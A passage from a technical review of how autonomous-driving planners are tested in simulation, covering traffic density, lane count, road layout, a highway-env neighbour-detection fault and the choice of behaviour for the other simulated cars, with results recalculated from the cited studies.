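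| Vehicles per hour | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement error (ADE) | 0.24 m | 0.28 m | 0.33 m | 0.41 m | 0.48 m |

The error of their best model doubled from the lightest traffic to the heaviest, whereas the error fell in the earlier example of the planner that drives too fast. More traffic at a roundabout also means more yielding and stopping, and it is hard to forecast when a waiting car will set off. This difficulty probably added more error than any drop in speed removed. Dividing the error by the distance travelled at each traffic level would show how far the two effects offset each other.

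Zhou and colleagues identify the step from 1,000 to 1,300 vehicles per hour as a threshold at which the error accelerates. But their traffic levels are unevenly spaced. For each additional 100 vehicles per hour, the error rises by 2.0, 1.0, 2.7 and 3.5 centimetres over the successive steps. The rise is steepest at the last step, which fits a gradual increase better than a threshold.

These results are also based on little data. Only 68 of the 449 vehicle trajectories were for testing, fewer than three per condition and about 14 per traffic level. The steady rise across five levels is unlikely to be due to chance, but how much it rises from one level to the next is uncertain.

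The weather results are harder to interpret. The error was 0.28 metres at noon in clear weather and 0.42 metres in hard rain. In the simulation, hard rain slows the cars by 20%, which should by itself reduce an error measured in metres. Poor visibility does not explain the rise either, because the models forecast from recorded motion.

The same model had an error of 0.312 metres on real recordings from a German roundabout, compared with 0.187 metres for a model trained on such recordings. The first model had therefore learned something useful about real traffic from simulated data, but this test combined all traffic levels, so it does not show whether the error also doubles on real roads. The experiment involved no planner, so it provides no evidence about collisions.

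### Failures with 0, 20 and 40 vehicles

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a closed-loop test of a planner trained by reinforcement learning in CARLA. During training, a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, assesses how risky a scene looks, and its assessment is part of the reward. The finished planner drives without the vision-language model.

They trained it in one town with 20 other vehicles, then tested it in the same town with 0, 20 and 40. Two other reinforcement-learned planners, ChatScene-PPO and VLM-RL, went through the same training and tests. Three separately trained copies of each planner drove ten routes, giving 30 runs per planner at each density. The column of other failures below is what remains after subtracting successes and collisions, assuming at most one collision per run.

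| Planner | Other vehicles | Success | Collision | Other failure | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 0 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 15.7 km/h |
| | 20 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 14.8 km/h |
| | 40 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 14.7 km/h |
| VLM-RL | 0 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 17.9 km/h |
| | 20 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 14.4 km/h |
| | 40 | 27% | 50% | 23% | 11.5 km/h |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0 | 70% | 0% | 30% | 16.4 km/h |
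| | 20 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 14.5 km/h |
| | 40 | 33% | 30% | 37% | 10.7 km/h |

The runs without other vehicles are the most useful part of the design. DriveVLM-RL failed 30% of them without hitting anything. A run also ends if the car drifts more than three metres from the centre of its lane, so some of these failures may be steering errors. With 40 vehicles, DriveVLM-RL failed 67% of runs, and without the empty-road results a reader might have blamed traffic for all of those failures. Collisions account for 30 of the 37 percentage points by which the failure rate rose.

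The ranking of the planners also changed, with ChatScene-PPO going from best on empty roads to worst with 40 vehicles. It hardly slowed down as traffic grew, while DriveVLM-RL cut its speed by a third. Testing at only one density would have given a misleading ranking. However, DriveVLM-RL's lead over VLM-RL in dense traffic was small, with ten successful runs out of 30 against eight.

Lower speed affects the collision figures too. When traffic increased from 20 to 40 vehicles, DriveVLM-RL's collisions per run rose by half, from 0.20 to 0.30. But the average run also shortened from 187 to 127 metres, so collisions per kilometre more than doubled, from about 1.1 to 2.4. ChatScene-PPO collided more often as traffic grew, but its average speed on impact fell from 8.9 to 4.8 km/h. Whether density made its driving more dangerous depends on how one weighs the frequency of collisions against their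 speed.

Huang and colleagues also tested the planners in four towns not used in training. Average success fell to 14.3% for ChatScene-PPO, 6.8% for VLM-RL and 5.8% for DriveVLM-RL. DriveVLM-RL's success rate fell by 51 percentage points in the new towns, compared with 24 when traffic doubled in the familiar town. It also failed differently in the new towns, colliding in about 29% of runs and failing in some other way in about 66%. Its trouble there was mostly with following the road. Its collisions were still the mildest of the three planners' in every new town, at an average of 4.9 km/h against about 11 km/h for the other two.

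The towns differ in size, and Huang and colleagues count vehicles per town. If the count stays the same, a larger town has fewer vehicles per kilometre, so towns being compared can differ in density as well as layout.

### Following at a distance, and crashing at the start

A planner can score well in light traffic while dealing with few other cars. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven planners on three-lane highway-env roads at low, medium and high density, with 100 runs of 60 seconds per planner at each density. The LA-RL planner uses a small language model to decide whether to keep the lane or change to the left or right. A separate controller then calculates steering and acceleration under constraints on the distance to other cars.

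| Planner | Success, low density | Success, medium density | Success, high density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| PPO (Attention) | 94% | 22% | 2% |
| DQN (MLP) | 67% | 24% | 7% |
| PPO (MLP) | 60% | 12% | 5% |
| SO-DM | 32% | 3% | 0% |
| DRB-FSM | 29% | 10% | 2% |
| DQN (CNN) | 4% | 0% | 0% |

PPO (Attention), an ordinary reinforcement-learned planner, nearly matched LA-RL in light traffic, but it averaged 20.0 m/s and changed lane only six times in 100 runs. Shu and colleagues describe this as passive car-following. Under highway-env's default settings, the other cars start ahead at 21 to 24 m/s, so a planner that holds 20 m/s may fall behind them and never need to overtake. In that case, its 94% result is evidence that it can keep its lane at a steady speed, but not much evidence that it can overtake. The difference between the planners is clearer in lane changes and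 distance covered. LA-RL changed lane about four times per run and covered 1,322 metres on average, against 1,150 for PPO (Attention).

Shu and colleagues trained a separate model for each density, so the table does not measure generalisation to new densities. PPO (Attention)'s fall from 94% to 2% means that the same method failed to produce a competent planner in dense traffic, but it doesn't show how the planner trained in light traffic would have performed there.

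A second experiment by Shu and colleagues tests this. They trained LA-RL on four lanes at density 2, then ran it for 30 seconds at a time in that setting and on five lanes at densities 2.5 and 3. Its success rates were 97.5%, 92.5% and 80.0%. Hybrid-Driving, an earlier planner that combines a language model with driving rules, scored 80%, 72.5% and 45% in the same settings. Both planners did worse as density rose, but the lane count also changed between the first two settings.

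The average driving times suggest a further reason for the decline. On five lanes at density 3, LA-RL drove for an average of 24.38 seconds. The 80% of runs that succeeded lasted the full 30 seconds and contribute 24 seconds to that average, so the failed runs must have lasted only about two seconds on average. The same calculation gives about two seconds for the failures at density 2.5 and three seconds at density 2. Nearly all the failures therefore came right after the start, when the next car may be little more than a metre away. The 20% failure rate at density 3 equals the chance that the next car starts in the ego vehicle's lane, though this could be a coincidence.

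Shu and colleagues show one run in which LA-RL starts very close behind another car and avoids a crash by braking and moving to the next lane. But the decline from 97.5% to 80% seems to come mostly from emergencies in the first few seconds. LA-RL's average speed was almost identical in the three settings, at about 20.6 m/s, and it nearly always finished once it had survived the start.

### Density combined with unfamiliar drivers

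An older experiment varied how other drivers behaved while keeping the training density the same, at about 11 vehicles per kilometre of lane on a two-lane freeway. In *Autonomous Vehicle Decision and Control through Reinforcement Learning with Traffic Flow Randomization*, Lin, Xie and Liu (2024) trained one planner among cars that all followed the same rules with the same parameter values. They trained another among cars that each had its own randomly drawn values for seven parameters, including time gap, top speed, braking and willingness to change lane.

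They then raised the inflow and tested both planners in more realistic traffic, in which the cars near the ego vehicle plan their own trajectories. Each figure below comes from 1,000 runs.

| Road and inflow in vehicles per second | Trained with identical drivers | Trained with varied drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, 0.14 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Freeway, 0.18 | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| Freeway, 0.20 | 66.5% | 99.9% |
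| Merge, 0.56 | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| Merge, 0.72 | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Merge, 0.89 | 91.9% | 98.2% |

On the freeway, the first planner scored 100% in the traffic it trained in. Switching to the more realistic traffic at the same inflow lowered its score by only about one percentage point. Also raising the inflow by 43% lowered it by another 32 points. The planner trained with varied drivers handled the same increase, although it had not trained in denser traffic. The first planner had apparently learned to rely on other cars driving in one style, and this mattered far more once those cars were close by.

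A test at the original inflow alone would have missed the weakness almost entirely. The merge results show how much the road matters, since inflow there rose by a larger proportion (59%) but success fell by only four points. A limit on the number of vehicles in the input is unlikely to explain the freeway result, because both planners received data on the same four neighbours (the cars ahead and behind in each of the two lanes) and only one planner failed.

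Lin and colleagues repeated the training, holding one parameter fixed each time. Variation in top speed mattered most. Without it, the success rate at the merge in traffic with varied drivers fell from 99.3% to 65.0%.

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests planners at two traffic densities while an attacker disturbs them by a fixed amount. With a disturbance of 0.01, none of the comparison planners did noticeably worse in the denser traffic. At 0.03, three standard reinforcement-learned planners did. A fourth planner's success rate in the denser traffic fell from around 80% to below 10%, but only when the disturbance grew further. The effect of density depended on the size of the disturbance, which statisticians call an interaction. A result such as "density has no effect" therefore applies only under the test's other conditions.

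The traffic density used in training also matters, though a planner may tolerate moderate errors in it. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method that adapts a planner from Boston to Singapore in simulation, using an estimate of Singapore's traffic density to choose vehicles' starting points and destinations. Moderate errors in the estimate barely changed the result, but large ones clearly lowered the success rate.

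### When success stays level

In some experiments, density had almost no effect on success. In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that controls every car in a MetaDrive scene, then changed the number of cars. A new car replaced each one that finished or crashed, so density stayed roughly constant during a run. The middle number of cars in each row is the one they trained with. Time is a car's average time on the road divided by the success rate.

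| Layout | Number of cars | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 10, 15, 20 | 99.7%, 99%, 98% | 165, 166, 170 |
| Intersection | 20, 30, 40 | 95.5%, 97%, 94% | 319, 332, 362 |
| Roundabout | 20, 30, 40 | 99%, 99%, 98% | 389, 404, 415 |
| Bottleneck | 20, 25, 30 | 99%, 99%, 97.8% | 227, 244, 245 |
| Tollgate | 30, 40, 45 | 99%, 99%, 99% | 372, 371, 374 |

Doubling the number of cars at the intersection or roundabout changed the success rate by less than two percentage points, and Ahmad and colleagues conclude that density does not affect it. The system has two advantages that a planner in ordinary traffic lacks. All the cars run the same policy and learned to cooperate, and a set of constraints keeps each car from taking actions that would bring it too close to another.

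Denser traffic instead increased the time, which rose by 14% at the intersection when the number of cars went from 20 to 40. A small part of this increase comes from dividing by a lower success rate, but the average time on the road still rose by about 12% because the cars stayed safe by waiting. The effect of density is therefore clear in the time, but a study that reported only success would have missed it.

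*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) reports very high success from empty roads to dense traffic, on tasks that include merging and crossing an intersection without traffic lights. The planner trained on each task before the test, so the results are evidence that it can learn these tasks at several densities, but they do not establish that a planner trained on one task could do another.

A planner's success rate can also stay level as traffic gets denser because it is already too low to fall much. *DiDrive* (2026) compares seven planners at three traffic densities in a CARLA town that they had not trained in. The weakest succeeded in 8% of runs in light traffic and 7% in both medium and heavy traffic. Its rate barely changed only because it failed in nearly all runs at every density. Another planner's rate fell from 81% in light traffic to 65% in medium and 35% in heavy, while the DiDrive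 planner's fell from 89% to 86% and then 81%.

*ScenePilot* (2026) has the same problem at the other end of the scale. Its method steers one car to provoke a collision with the planner's car during a left turn across oncoming traffic. The three planners collided in 89% of runs on average without additional cars, and in 91% with either 30 or 50 added. One planner collided in 99% of runs at all three traffic levels. Because the collision rate starts so high, the test cannot show much about the effect of ordinary traffic.

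### Telling harder traffic from poor generalisation

A drop in success at a new density may reflect harder conditions, unfamiliar ones or both, as with UrbanDriver's lower scores outside Las Vegas. A fixed rule-based planner can serve as a reference because it has no training density. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) uses one that relies on IDM for car-following and MOBIL for lane changes. The learned planners outperformed it from very calm to dense traffic, including at densities above those in training, where two of them seemed to outperform the others. Beating the reference across densities is better evidence of generalisation than a steady score would be, because the comparison takes some account of how hard each density is, although a weak or very cautious reference is easy to beat.

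A closer comparison would use a second copy of the learned planner, trained at the new density. Suppose the original scores 95% in light traffic and 70% in dense traffic, and the copy trained in dense traffic scores 75% there. About 20 of the 25 points lost would reflect harder traffic, and the other five the unfamiliar density. If the copy scored 94%, almost all the loss would come from the original's poor generalisation to dense traffic. Shu and colleagues' separately trained models could serve as such copies if each were also run at the other two densities.

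Success could rise with density, although it did not clearly do so in any of these experiments. A rise is most likely where congestion slows everyone down and leaves the ego vehicle little to do except follow. It could also happen with a planner trained only in heavy traffic, because such a planner might rely on the car ahead to set its speed and take a bend too fast when the road is empty.

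## Changing lane count and road layout

Several of the density tests above also changed the number of lanes. Adding a lane changes the planner's task even if the traffic in each lane stays the same. Moving from a highway to a merge or a roundabout changes much more, including speeds, who has to yield, how long a run lasts and often the reward.

### What an added lane changes

On a one-lane road, a car has two immediate neighbours, one ahead and one behind, and its planner chooses only a speed. On a two-lane road, it has four neighbours and can change lane in one direction. In the middle lane of three, it has six and can move either way. A fourth or fifth lane adds no more immediate neighbours, so going from four lanes to five, as Shu and colleagues did, changes the task less than going from two to three.

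A third lane also allows cars in the left and right lanes to move into the same gap in the middle lane, a conflict that cannot occur with only two lanes. To anticipate this, a planner needs data on cars two lanes away.

More lanes give a car more ways to avoid a collision. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard, and each neighbouring lane has a usable gap 30% of the time, independently of the other. A car with one neighbouring lane can move over 30% of the time, and a car with two can do so 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²). But a car with two neighbouring lanes also has to deal with drivers cutting in from both sides.

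The model's input may not fit the new road. EnvPool, a library for running many simulations in parallel, gives five rows as the default input for highway-env's straight road. One row describes the ego vehicle, which leaves four rows for other vehicles, although the ego vehicle may have six immediate neighbours. Lane numbers can cause similar trouble, because a planner trained only on lanes 0 and 1 has never received a 2 as input. A planner that takes an image or a grid of its surroundings avoids these format problems because an extra lane only fills more cells, but it may still not have learned what to do with that lane.

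### Three lanes from two-lane models

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, built a planner for two-lane roads in CARLA and then extended it to three lanes. It uses 11 small neural networks to estimate the total future reward (the Q-value) of speeding up, holding speed, slowing down or changing lane. A hand-written rule uses speeds and braking limits to check whether the car is at a safe distance from each of four neighbouring vehicles, and a table converts the results into a list of allowed actions. If the first network's choice is not on the list, a network without that action chooses among the other three, and so on.

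They trained it on two lanes at one traffic level, C, and tested it at six:

| Level | Vehicles | Distance between vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20–30 m |
| B | 16 | 15–25 m |
| C (training) | 24 | 10–20 m |
| D | 32 | 8–16 m |
| E | 40 | 6–12 m |
| F | 44 | 5–10 m |

If these distances are bumper to bumper and each car is five metres long, the range is roughly 33 to 80 vehicles per kilometre of lane. The planner remained nearly free of collisions at every level, while an ordinary reinforcement-learned planner did much worse as traffic grew denser. Five of the six levels were held out from training, so this is proper evidence that the planner generalises across density on two lanes, but only in slow traffic. The other cars start at 5 to 6 m/s, and the ego vehicle cannot exceed 10 m/s. At full braking, it can stop in 8.3 metres from 10 m/s but would need 75 metres from 30 m/s.

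Much of the steadiness probably comes from the hand-written rule. In ordinary two-lane traffic, the reinforcement-learned planner without a safety check finished only 8.6% of its runs without a collision. A planner that tries actions in order of Q-value until one passes a safety check finished 100%, the same as the full system. A rule based on distances and speeds applies at any traffic density without being trained for each one.

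Yan and colleagues reduce a three-lane road to two-lane problems. A car in an outer lane ignores the far lane. A car in the middle lane runs two two-lane models, one for the left and middle lanes and one for the middle and right lanes, and follows the model with the higher Q-value. If the left model gives changing lane a Q-value of 41 and the right model gives holding speed 39, the car moves left. Neither model receives all six neighbours at once, and choosing the higher Q-value favours whichever model is overestimating.

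| Road | Traffic | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | ordinary | 0% |
| Three lanes | ordinary | 0% |
| Two lanes | cars that force their way in | 7.1% |
| Three lanes | cars that force their way in | 13.4% |

The collision rate nearly doubled in the hostile traffic. But cars can force their way into the middle lane from two sides instead of one, so the ego vehicle may have faced up to twice as many attempts, which could account for almost the whole increase. Counting collisions per attempt would show whether the three-lane method also handles each attempt worse.

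The three-lane result is mainly evidence for the adapter, which engineers designed to reduce three lanes to two, so the networks did not have to learn to handle a third lane. Yan and colleagues tested three lanes only at level C and without a comparison planner. They describe level C traffic for both training and testing on the three-lane road, so that road does not appear to have been held out from training. The adapter is still useful because it lets engineers reuse a two-lane planner on a wider road. Testing the same adapter with a simple rule-based planner would show how much the learned part contributes.

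An experiment on two lanes with hostile traffic supports the same conclusion. Removing the hand-designed mappings, which include rules for cars that straddle a lane line, cut the share of collision-free runs from 92.9% to 37.7%. Removing the "reward machine", a hand-written scheme that rewards speed only while the car keeps its safe distances, lowered the share only to 87.1%.

### Forecast error on highways, merges and roundabouts

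Motion-prediction studies can run similar models on recordings from different road layouts. In *Evaluation of Differentially Constrained Motion Models for Graph-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Westny, Oskarsson and colleagues (2023) did this with German highways and roundabouts, forecasting motion up to five seconds ahead.

| Average displacement error (ADE) | Highway | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned model | 0.25 m | 0.98 m |
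| Constant acceleration | 0.78 m | 4.83 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.49 m | 6.49 m |
| Learned error as a share of constant acceleration | 32% | 20% |
| Learned error as a share of constant velocity | 17% | 15% |

The learned model's error was four times as large at roundabouts as on highways. The simple forecasts did even worse at roundabouts, because a car that follows a bend soon leaves a straight line. The ratio of the learned model's error to theirs was no higher at roundabouts than on highways. This ratio is a better guide to what the model has learned, though the raw error is still useful for judging how uncertain a planner will be about other cars. Neither measures transfer between layouts, since Westny and colleagues trained a separate model for each layout and gave it different inputs, such as the distance from the lane's centre on highways and the angle around the centre at roundabouts.

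In *Utilizing Hybrid Trajectory Prediction Models to Recognize Highly Interactive Traffic Scenarios*, Zipfl, Spickermann and Zöllner (2023) compared a forecasting model that takes an image of the scene with one that adds a graph showing which cars are following, beside or crossing each other. They report average improvements of 71% for highway and merging scenes, 78% for intersections and 91% for roundabouts.

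Those percentages are actually the error that remained. At one merge, the final error fell from 0.88 to 0.60 metres. The second figure is 68% of the first, and the paper lists this as an improvement of about 69%. Recalculating from the individual locations reverses the order:

| Layout | Locations | Final error (FDE), image only | Final error (FDE), with graph | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
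| Merge | 2 | 1.06 m | 0.75 m | 29% |
| Intersection | 3 | 1.76 m | 1.32 m | 24% |
| Roundabout | 4 | 1.69 m | 1.56 m | 9% |

The graph helped least at roundabouts, and at one of them the error rose from 2.29 to 2.44 metres. This is probably because the graph contains no information about road shape, so a model using only the graph predicts that the car will drive straight ahead. Zipfl and colleagues found that the combined model relied on the graph less when the path curved. The reductions in error do not show how much information about interaction helps by itself, because the image also shows the other cars and the combined model is larger.

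The final error varied more between individual roundabouts than between the three layout types. With the graph, it ranged from 0.96 metres at one roundabout to 2.44 at another, and the lower figure is close to the 0.90 metres at one of the merges. A result from a single roundabout is therefore a poor guide to roundabouts in general. The same limit applies to the newer CARLA-Round results, which come from one simulated roundabout.

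### Transfer from a merge to a roundabout

In *KoMA*, Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested whether experience from one road layout helps in another. Their planner uses GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, which receives a description of the traffic in words, along with similar situations from a memory of earlier runs and the decisions that worked in them. Training adds to this memory but doesn't change the model.

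The planner trained in highway-env on a merge with two main lanes. GPT-4 drove one car on the main road and another on the ramp, among five cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The success rate in 20 test scenarios rose from 30% without training to 70% after 40 rounds of training. At a roundabout, the planner succeeded 60% of the time without memory and 80% with the memory from the merge.

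The rise from 60% to 80% is the evidence of transfer, because only the memory changed. If the roundabout test also used 20 scenarios, the gain would be four runs, which is weak evidence. Also testing a memory built at the roundabout would have shown how much of the possible benefit the merge experience provided.

The planner's higher score at the roundabout than at the merge could come almost entirely from the number of cars under test, so it does not show that the planner handles roundabouts better. GPT-4 drove one car at the roundabout and two at the merge. Jiang and colleagues give the single car as a reason for the high score, along with the simpler task of controlling only speed before entering. If a merge run fails when either car fails, and the cars fail independently, the merge success rates of 30% and 70% per run correspond to 55% and 84% per car, close to the roundabout's 60% and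 80%.

Jiang and colleagues also used the memory from the two-lane main road on roads with one more or one fewer lane, and report that it still helped. They kept the density the same, so this test isolates the effect of lane count better than one that changes both.

### Adding cars at a roundabout

In *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) kept the layout fixed, using a two-lane roundabout in highway-env, and increased the number of cars that could interfere with the ego vehicle's entry from zero to four. Their planner, UWDT, learned from 5,400 runs by a search algorithm, with extra weight on the moments when an earlier version of the model had been uncertain. DT is the same model without the extra weight, SAC and CQL are planners trained by reinforcement learning, and BC imitates the search algorithm's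 choices. The last column below is the remainder.

| Planner | Reached the exit | Collision | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| UWDT | 98.75% | 1.25% | 0% |
| DT | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| SAC | 60% | 1.5% | 38.5% |
| CQL | 14% | 49% | 37% |
| BC | 0% | 41.25% | 58.75% |

With at most two interfering cars, UWDT, DT and SAC all earned close to the maximum reward. With three or four, SAC stopped to wait for a large gap, and its reward fell to about 0.8 because the reward includes speed. UWDT kept driving at close to the 16 m/s limit. Zhang and colleagues averaged these results over 20 runs per traffic level. Training had included every number of cars from zero to four, so the experiment measures how well the planners handle familiar densities.

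The 11-second time limit affects the ranking. SAC rarely collided, but it spent about three seconds of an average run nearly stationary, and it might have reached the exit more often with more time. BC drove at a steady 8 m/s, which covers only 88 metres in 11 seconds, so it may also have failed some runs because it ran out of time.

The planner makes two decisions per second, so a full run of 22 decisions lasts 11 seconds, but the results list it as 22 seconds. At 16 m/s, a car can travel at most 176 metres in 11 seconds, yet UWDT's reported travel distance is 334 metres. That figure matches the average speed multiplied by the number of half-second steps, so the true distance would be about 167 metres.

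UWDT averaged 15.3 m/s, which is unusually fast for this layout. The two lanes have radii of 20 and 24 metres, and a car taking them at 16 m/s would need a sideways acceleration of 12.8 or 10.7 m/s², more than ordinary tyres usually provide. UWDT's success therefore shows that it can time its entry in this simulator, but a real car would have to slow down for the bend and would meet different gaps in traffic.

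### When the ranking changes with the layout

*HanoiWorld* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper reversal between layouts. It compares three planners that learn to predict how a scene will develop and practise on those predictions. Each figure is the share of 100 runs with a collision.

| Planner | Highway | Merge | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HanoiWorld | 20% | 97% | 34% |
| DreamerV3 | 55% | 3% | 50% |
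| VQ-VAE | 100% | 29% | 57% |

HanoiWorld had the fewest collisions on the highway and at the roundabout, and by far the most at the merge. An average over the three layouts would hide this. But the road was not the only thing that changed:

| Setting | Highway | Merge | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | continuous | fixed choices | fixed choices |
| Time limit in steps | 200 | 800 | 800 |
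| Target speed | 23–27 m/s | 20–28 m/s | 8–15 m/s |
| Collision penalty | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| Lane changes | rewarded if well chosen | penalised | slightly penalised |

Tran and colleagues suspect that HanoiWorld learned to collide at the merge because colliding earned a steady reward. But its average reward there was 13.5, against 42.0 for DreamerV3, so colliding was a poor way to earn reward. Too little training is at least as plausible an explanation, since HanoiWorld trained for 5,000 steps, although with a pretrained image model, while the other two planners trained for 100,000. The table is good evidence that these planners have different weaknesses, but it cannot show that the shape of the road causes them.

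### The neighbour-detection fault in highway-env

KoMA, UWDT and HanoiWorld all drove among simulated cars with a serious blind spot. Their simulator, highway-env, builds complex roads from connected segments. According to the Farama Foundation's *Neighbour vehicles*, before version 1.12 the simulator searched only a car's current segment for the cars ahead and behind, so simulated drivers could not detect a car just across the boundary, even directly in front of them. The fault affected merges, exits, roundabouts, intersections, racetracks and U-turns. The straight *Highway* task is not on that list, so Shu and colleagues' density results should be unaffected.

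The effect can be large at a roundabout. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env*, the ring consists of eight segments, each 15 to 20 metres long, so a car 25 metres ahead is always on another segment. If that car has stopped and the driver behind is travelling at 10 m/s with a target speed of 16 m/s, the driver should brake at about 4.4 m/s², given highway-env's default IDM values and a time gap of 1.5 seconds. If the search finds no car ahead, the formula makes the driver accelerate at about 2.5 m/s². Lane changes are also affected, because MOBIL may not detect a car approaching from behind in the new lane.

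Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026) confirm that the fault made the other vehicles more likely to crash than they should be. Version 1.12, released on 6 July 2026, corrects it in new versions of the tasks, but the old ones keep the fault so that researchers can reproduce earlier results:

| Task | Keeps the fault | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | merge-v0 | merge-v1 |
| Roundabout | roundabout-v0 | roundabout-v1 |
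| Intersection | intersection-v0 and intersection-v1 | intersection-v2 |

The intersection task's version numbers are easy to misread. Farama explains that intersection-v1 has the same faulty search as v0 and allows only continuous actions. Installing the latest release is not enough if the code still requests a v0 task. Release 1.12.1 made further repairs in August, mainly to the intersection task, so researchers should report both the release and the task version.

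The fault most affects comparisons between the highway and other layouts. A planner that scores 95% on highway-v0 and 80% on roundabout-v0 may have lost some of the 15 points because the other drivers were worse. Rankings within one layout are more reliable because every planner meets the same faulty traffic, but the fault can change them too. For example, a cautious planner that brakes near a segment boundary may be hit from behind by a driver that cannot detect it, while a planner that never slows down avoids this. The fault alone cannot explain HanoiWorld's 97% collision rate, because DreamerV3 collided in only 3% of runs at the same merge.

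Researchers can measure the effect of correcting faulty simulated drivers by running the same trained planner in the old and corrected versions of the simulator, from the same starting positions. If the planner scores worse in the corrected version, it may have adapted to the faulty drivers. Retraining it in the corrected version would test that.

### Matching layouts before comparing them

Layout names bundle together speed, density, episode length, right-of-way and reward. highway-env's defaults show how far apart these can be:

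| Default setting | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other cars at the start | 50 | 4 | 10 |
| Speeds | other cars start at 21–24 m/s | ego targets of 0, 8 or 16 m/s | ego targets of 0, 4.5 or 9 m/s |
| Length of a run | 40 decisions | 11 s | 13 s |
| Main conflict | changing lane | entering a moving stream | crossing paths |
| Planner controls | speed and lane | speed and lane | speed |

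Run length alone can create a difference. If a planner has a constant 1% chance of crashing in each second, it finishes 67% of 40-second runs but 90% of 11-second runs. For a success rate $p$ over $T$ seconds, the crash rate per second is

$$\text{crash rate}=\frac{-\ln p}{T}$$

which gives about 0.01 in both cases. This correction assumes that the risk is spread evenly over time. At a roundabout or merge, most of the risk comes at entry, so collisions per attempted entry are easier to interpret. Runs should then last long enough for a cautious planner to finish, and waiting time should appear as a separate result.

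Collisions and completed manoeuvres should also be reported in separate columns. When Yan and colleagues tested planners on leaving a highway, one avoided collisions in 97.8% of runs but took the exit in only 0.1%. Their own planner had no collisions in ordinary traffic when merging or exiting, but it completed 89.8% of the merges and 80.2% of the exits. Total reward can't replace these measures because it isn't calculated the same way for each task. Yan and colleagues weighted speed at 70% for merging and 50% for exiting. Farama's highway-env also varies the reward by task, with a term for making room for merging traffic in the merge task but not in the roundabout task.

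To compare layouts, researchers can use the corrected task versions and give the planner the same inputs, actions, collision penalty and amount of training in each layout. They should also state whether the ego vehicle or the other traffic has to yield. Speeds should differ between a highway and a small roundabout, but researchers can match the time gaps between cars. They can then run a rule-based reference planner in each layout to get some idea of how hard the remaining differences make the task.

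Lane count is easier to isolate. When a highway-env test moves from four lanes at density 2 to five lanes, a density setting of about 2.2 keeps the number of vehicles per kilometre of lane the same, while about 1.8 keeps the number per kilometre of road the same. Running both settings shows whether a change in score depends on the extra lane or on the amount of traffic per lane. In the generic roundabout task, researchers can likewise change the number of lanes, the radius or the number of cars one at a time. This can reveal more about a planner's weakness than testing it on another named layout.

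## Choosing how the other cars behave

Two tests with the same road and starting positions can give different results if researchers choose different behavior for the other cars. On the harder set of scenarios in BehaviorBench, a test suite built by Distelzweig and colleagues, their self-play planner scored 59.5 out of 100 when copies of itself drove the other cars, 45.1 when those cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and 37.1 when they repeated their recorded movements.

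### Four kinds of traffic and their errors

In log replay, the other cars repeat recorded human driving and do not respond to the ego vehicle. The resulting error grows as the planner's driving departs from that of the human who drove the ego vehicle in the recording, so log replay can penalise a planner that drives safely but differently.

IDM cars respond only to what is ahead of them in their lane. Distelzweig and colleagues call them predictable and cooperative, while *nuPlan-R* describes them as uncooperative. Both descriptions fit, because the cars behave differently in different situations. An IDM car brakes reliably behind a slower ego vehicle, but at a junction it keeps to the centre of its lane and turns into the ego vehicle's path where a human would steer around it or yield. Some tests, such as interPlan, vary IDM's settings, but the cars still follow the same formula.

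Imitation-trained traffic copies recorded drivers. BehaviorBench uses SMART, a model trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of American traffic recordings. Every half-second, SMART picks each car's next movement from a fixed set of short motions, so a car travelling at 10 m/s covers five metres before it can respond to a change. Small errors also add up, as they do in an imitation-learned planner. When Distelzweig and colleagues let SMART drive the ego vehicle, it left the road in 3 to 7% of runs. SMART's training data also contain few examples of how people respond to a car that drives unlike a human.

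Traffic trained by self-play responds to everything around it, but it may develop habits that human drivers don't share. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a policy without any penalty for running stop signs. They watched 117 of its stop-sign violations and found that it generally stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that such conventions can work well among copies of a policy but be incompatible with people. They add a small amount of human driving data to the training, while *SPACeR* (2025) rewards cars for driving like a model trained on human data.

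### How BehaviorBench works

BehaviorBench has two sets of 1,000 scenarios, both from the Waymo recordings. The random set is a uniform sample. The interactive set contains the scenarios with the highest "interactivity score", which combines features such as crossing paths and nearby vehicles. In each run, the planner drives one car, a traffic model drives the others, and pedestrians and cyclists move as they did in the recording. The run ends when the planner's car reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road.

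Four of the eight kinds of traffic are IDM, SMART, log replay and self-play with a simple reward. The other four come from a single self-play network that can drive in an aggressive, normal or cautious style, or in a mixture of the three.

For each run, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-A)(1-R)\,G\,\times\,(0.2\,C+0.5\,L+0.3\,M)$$

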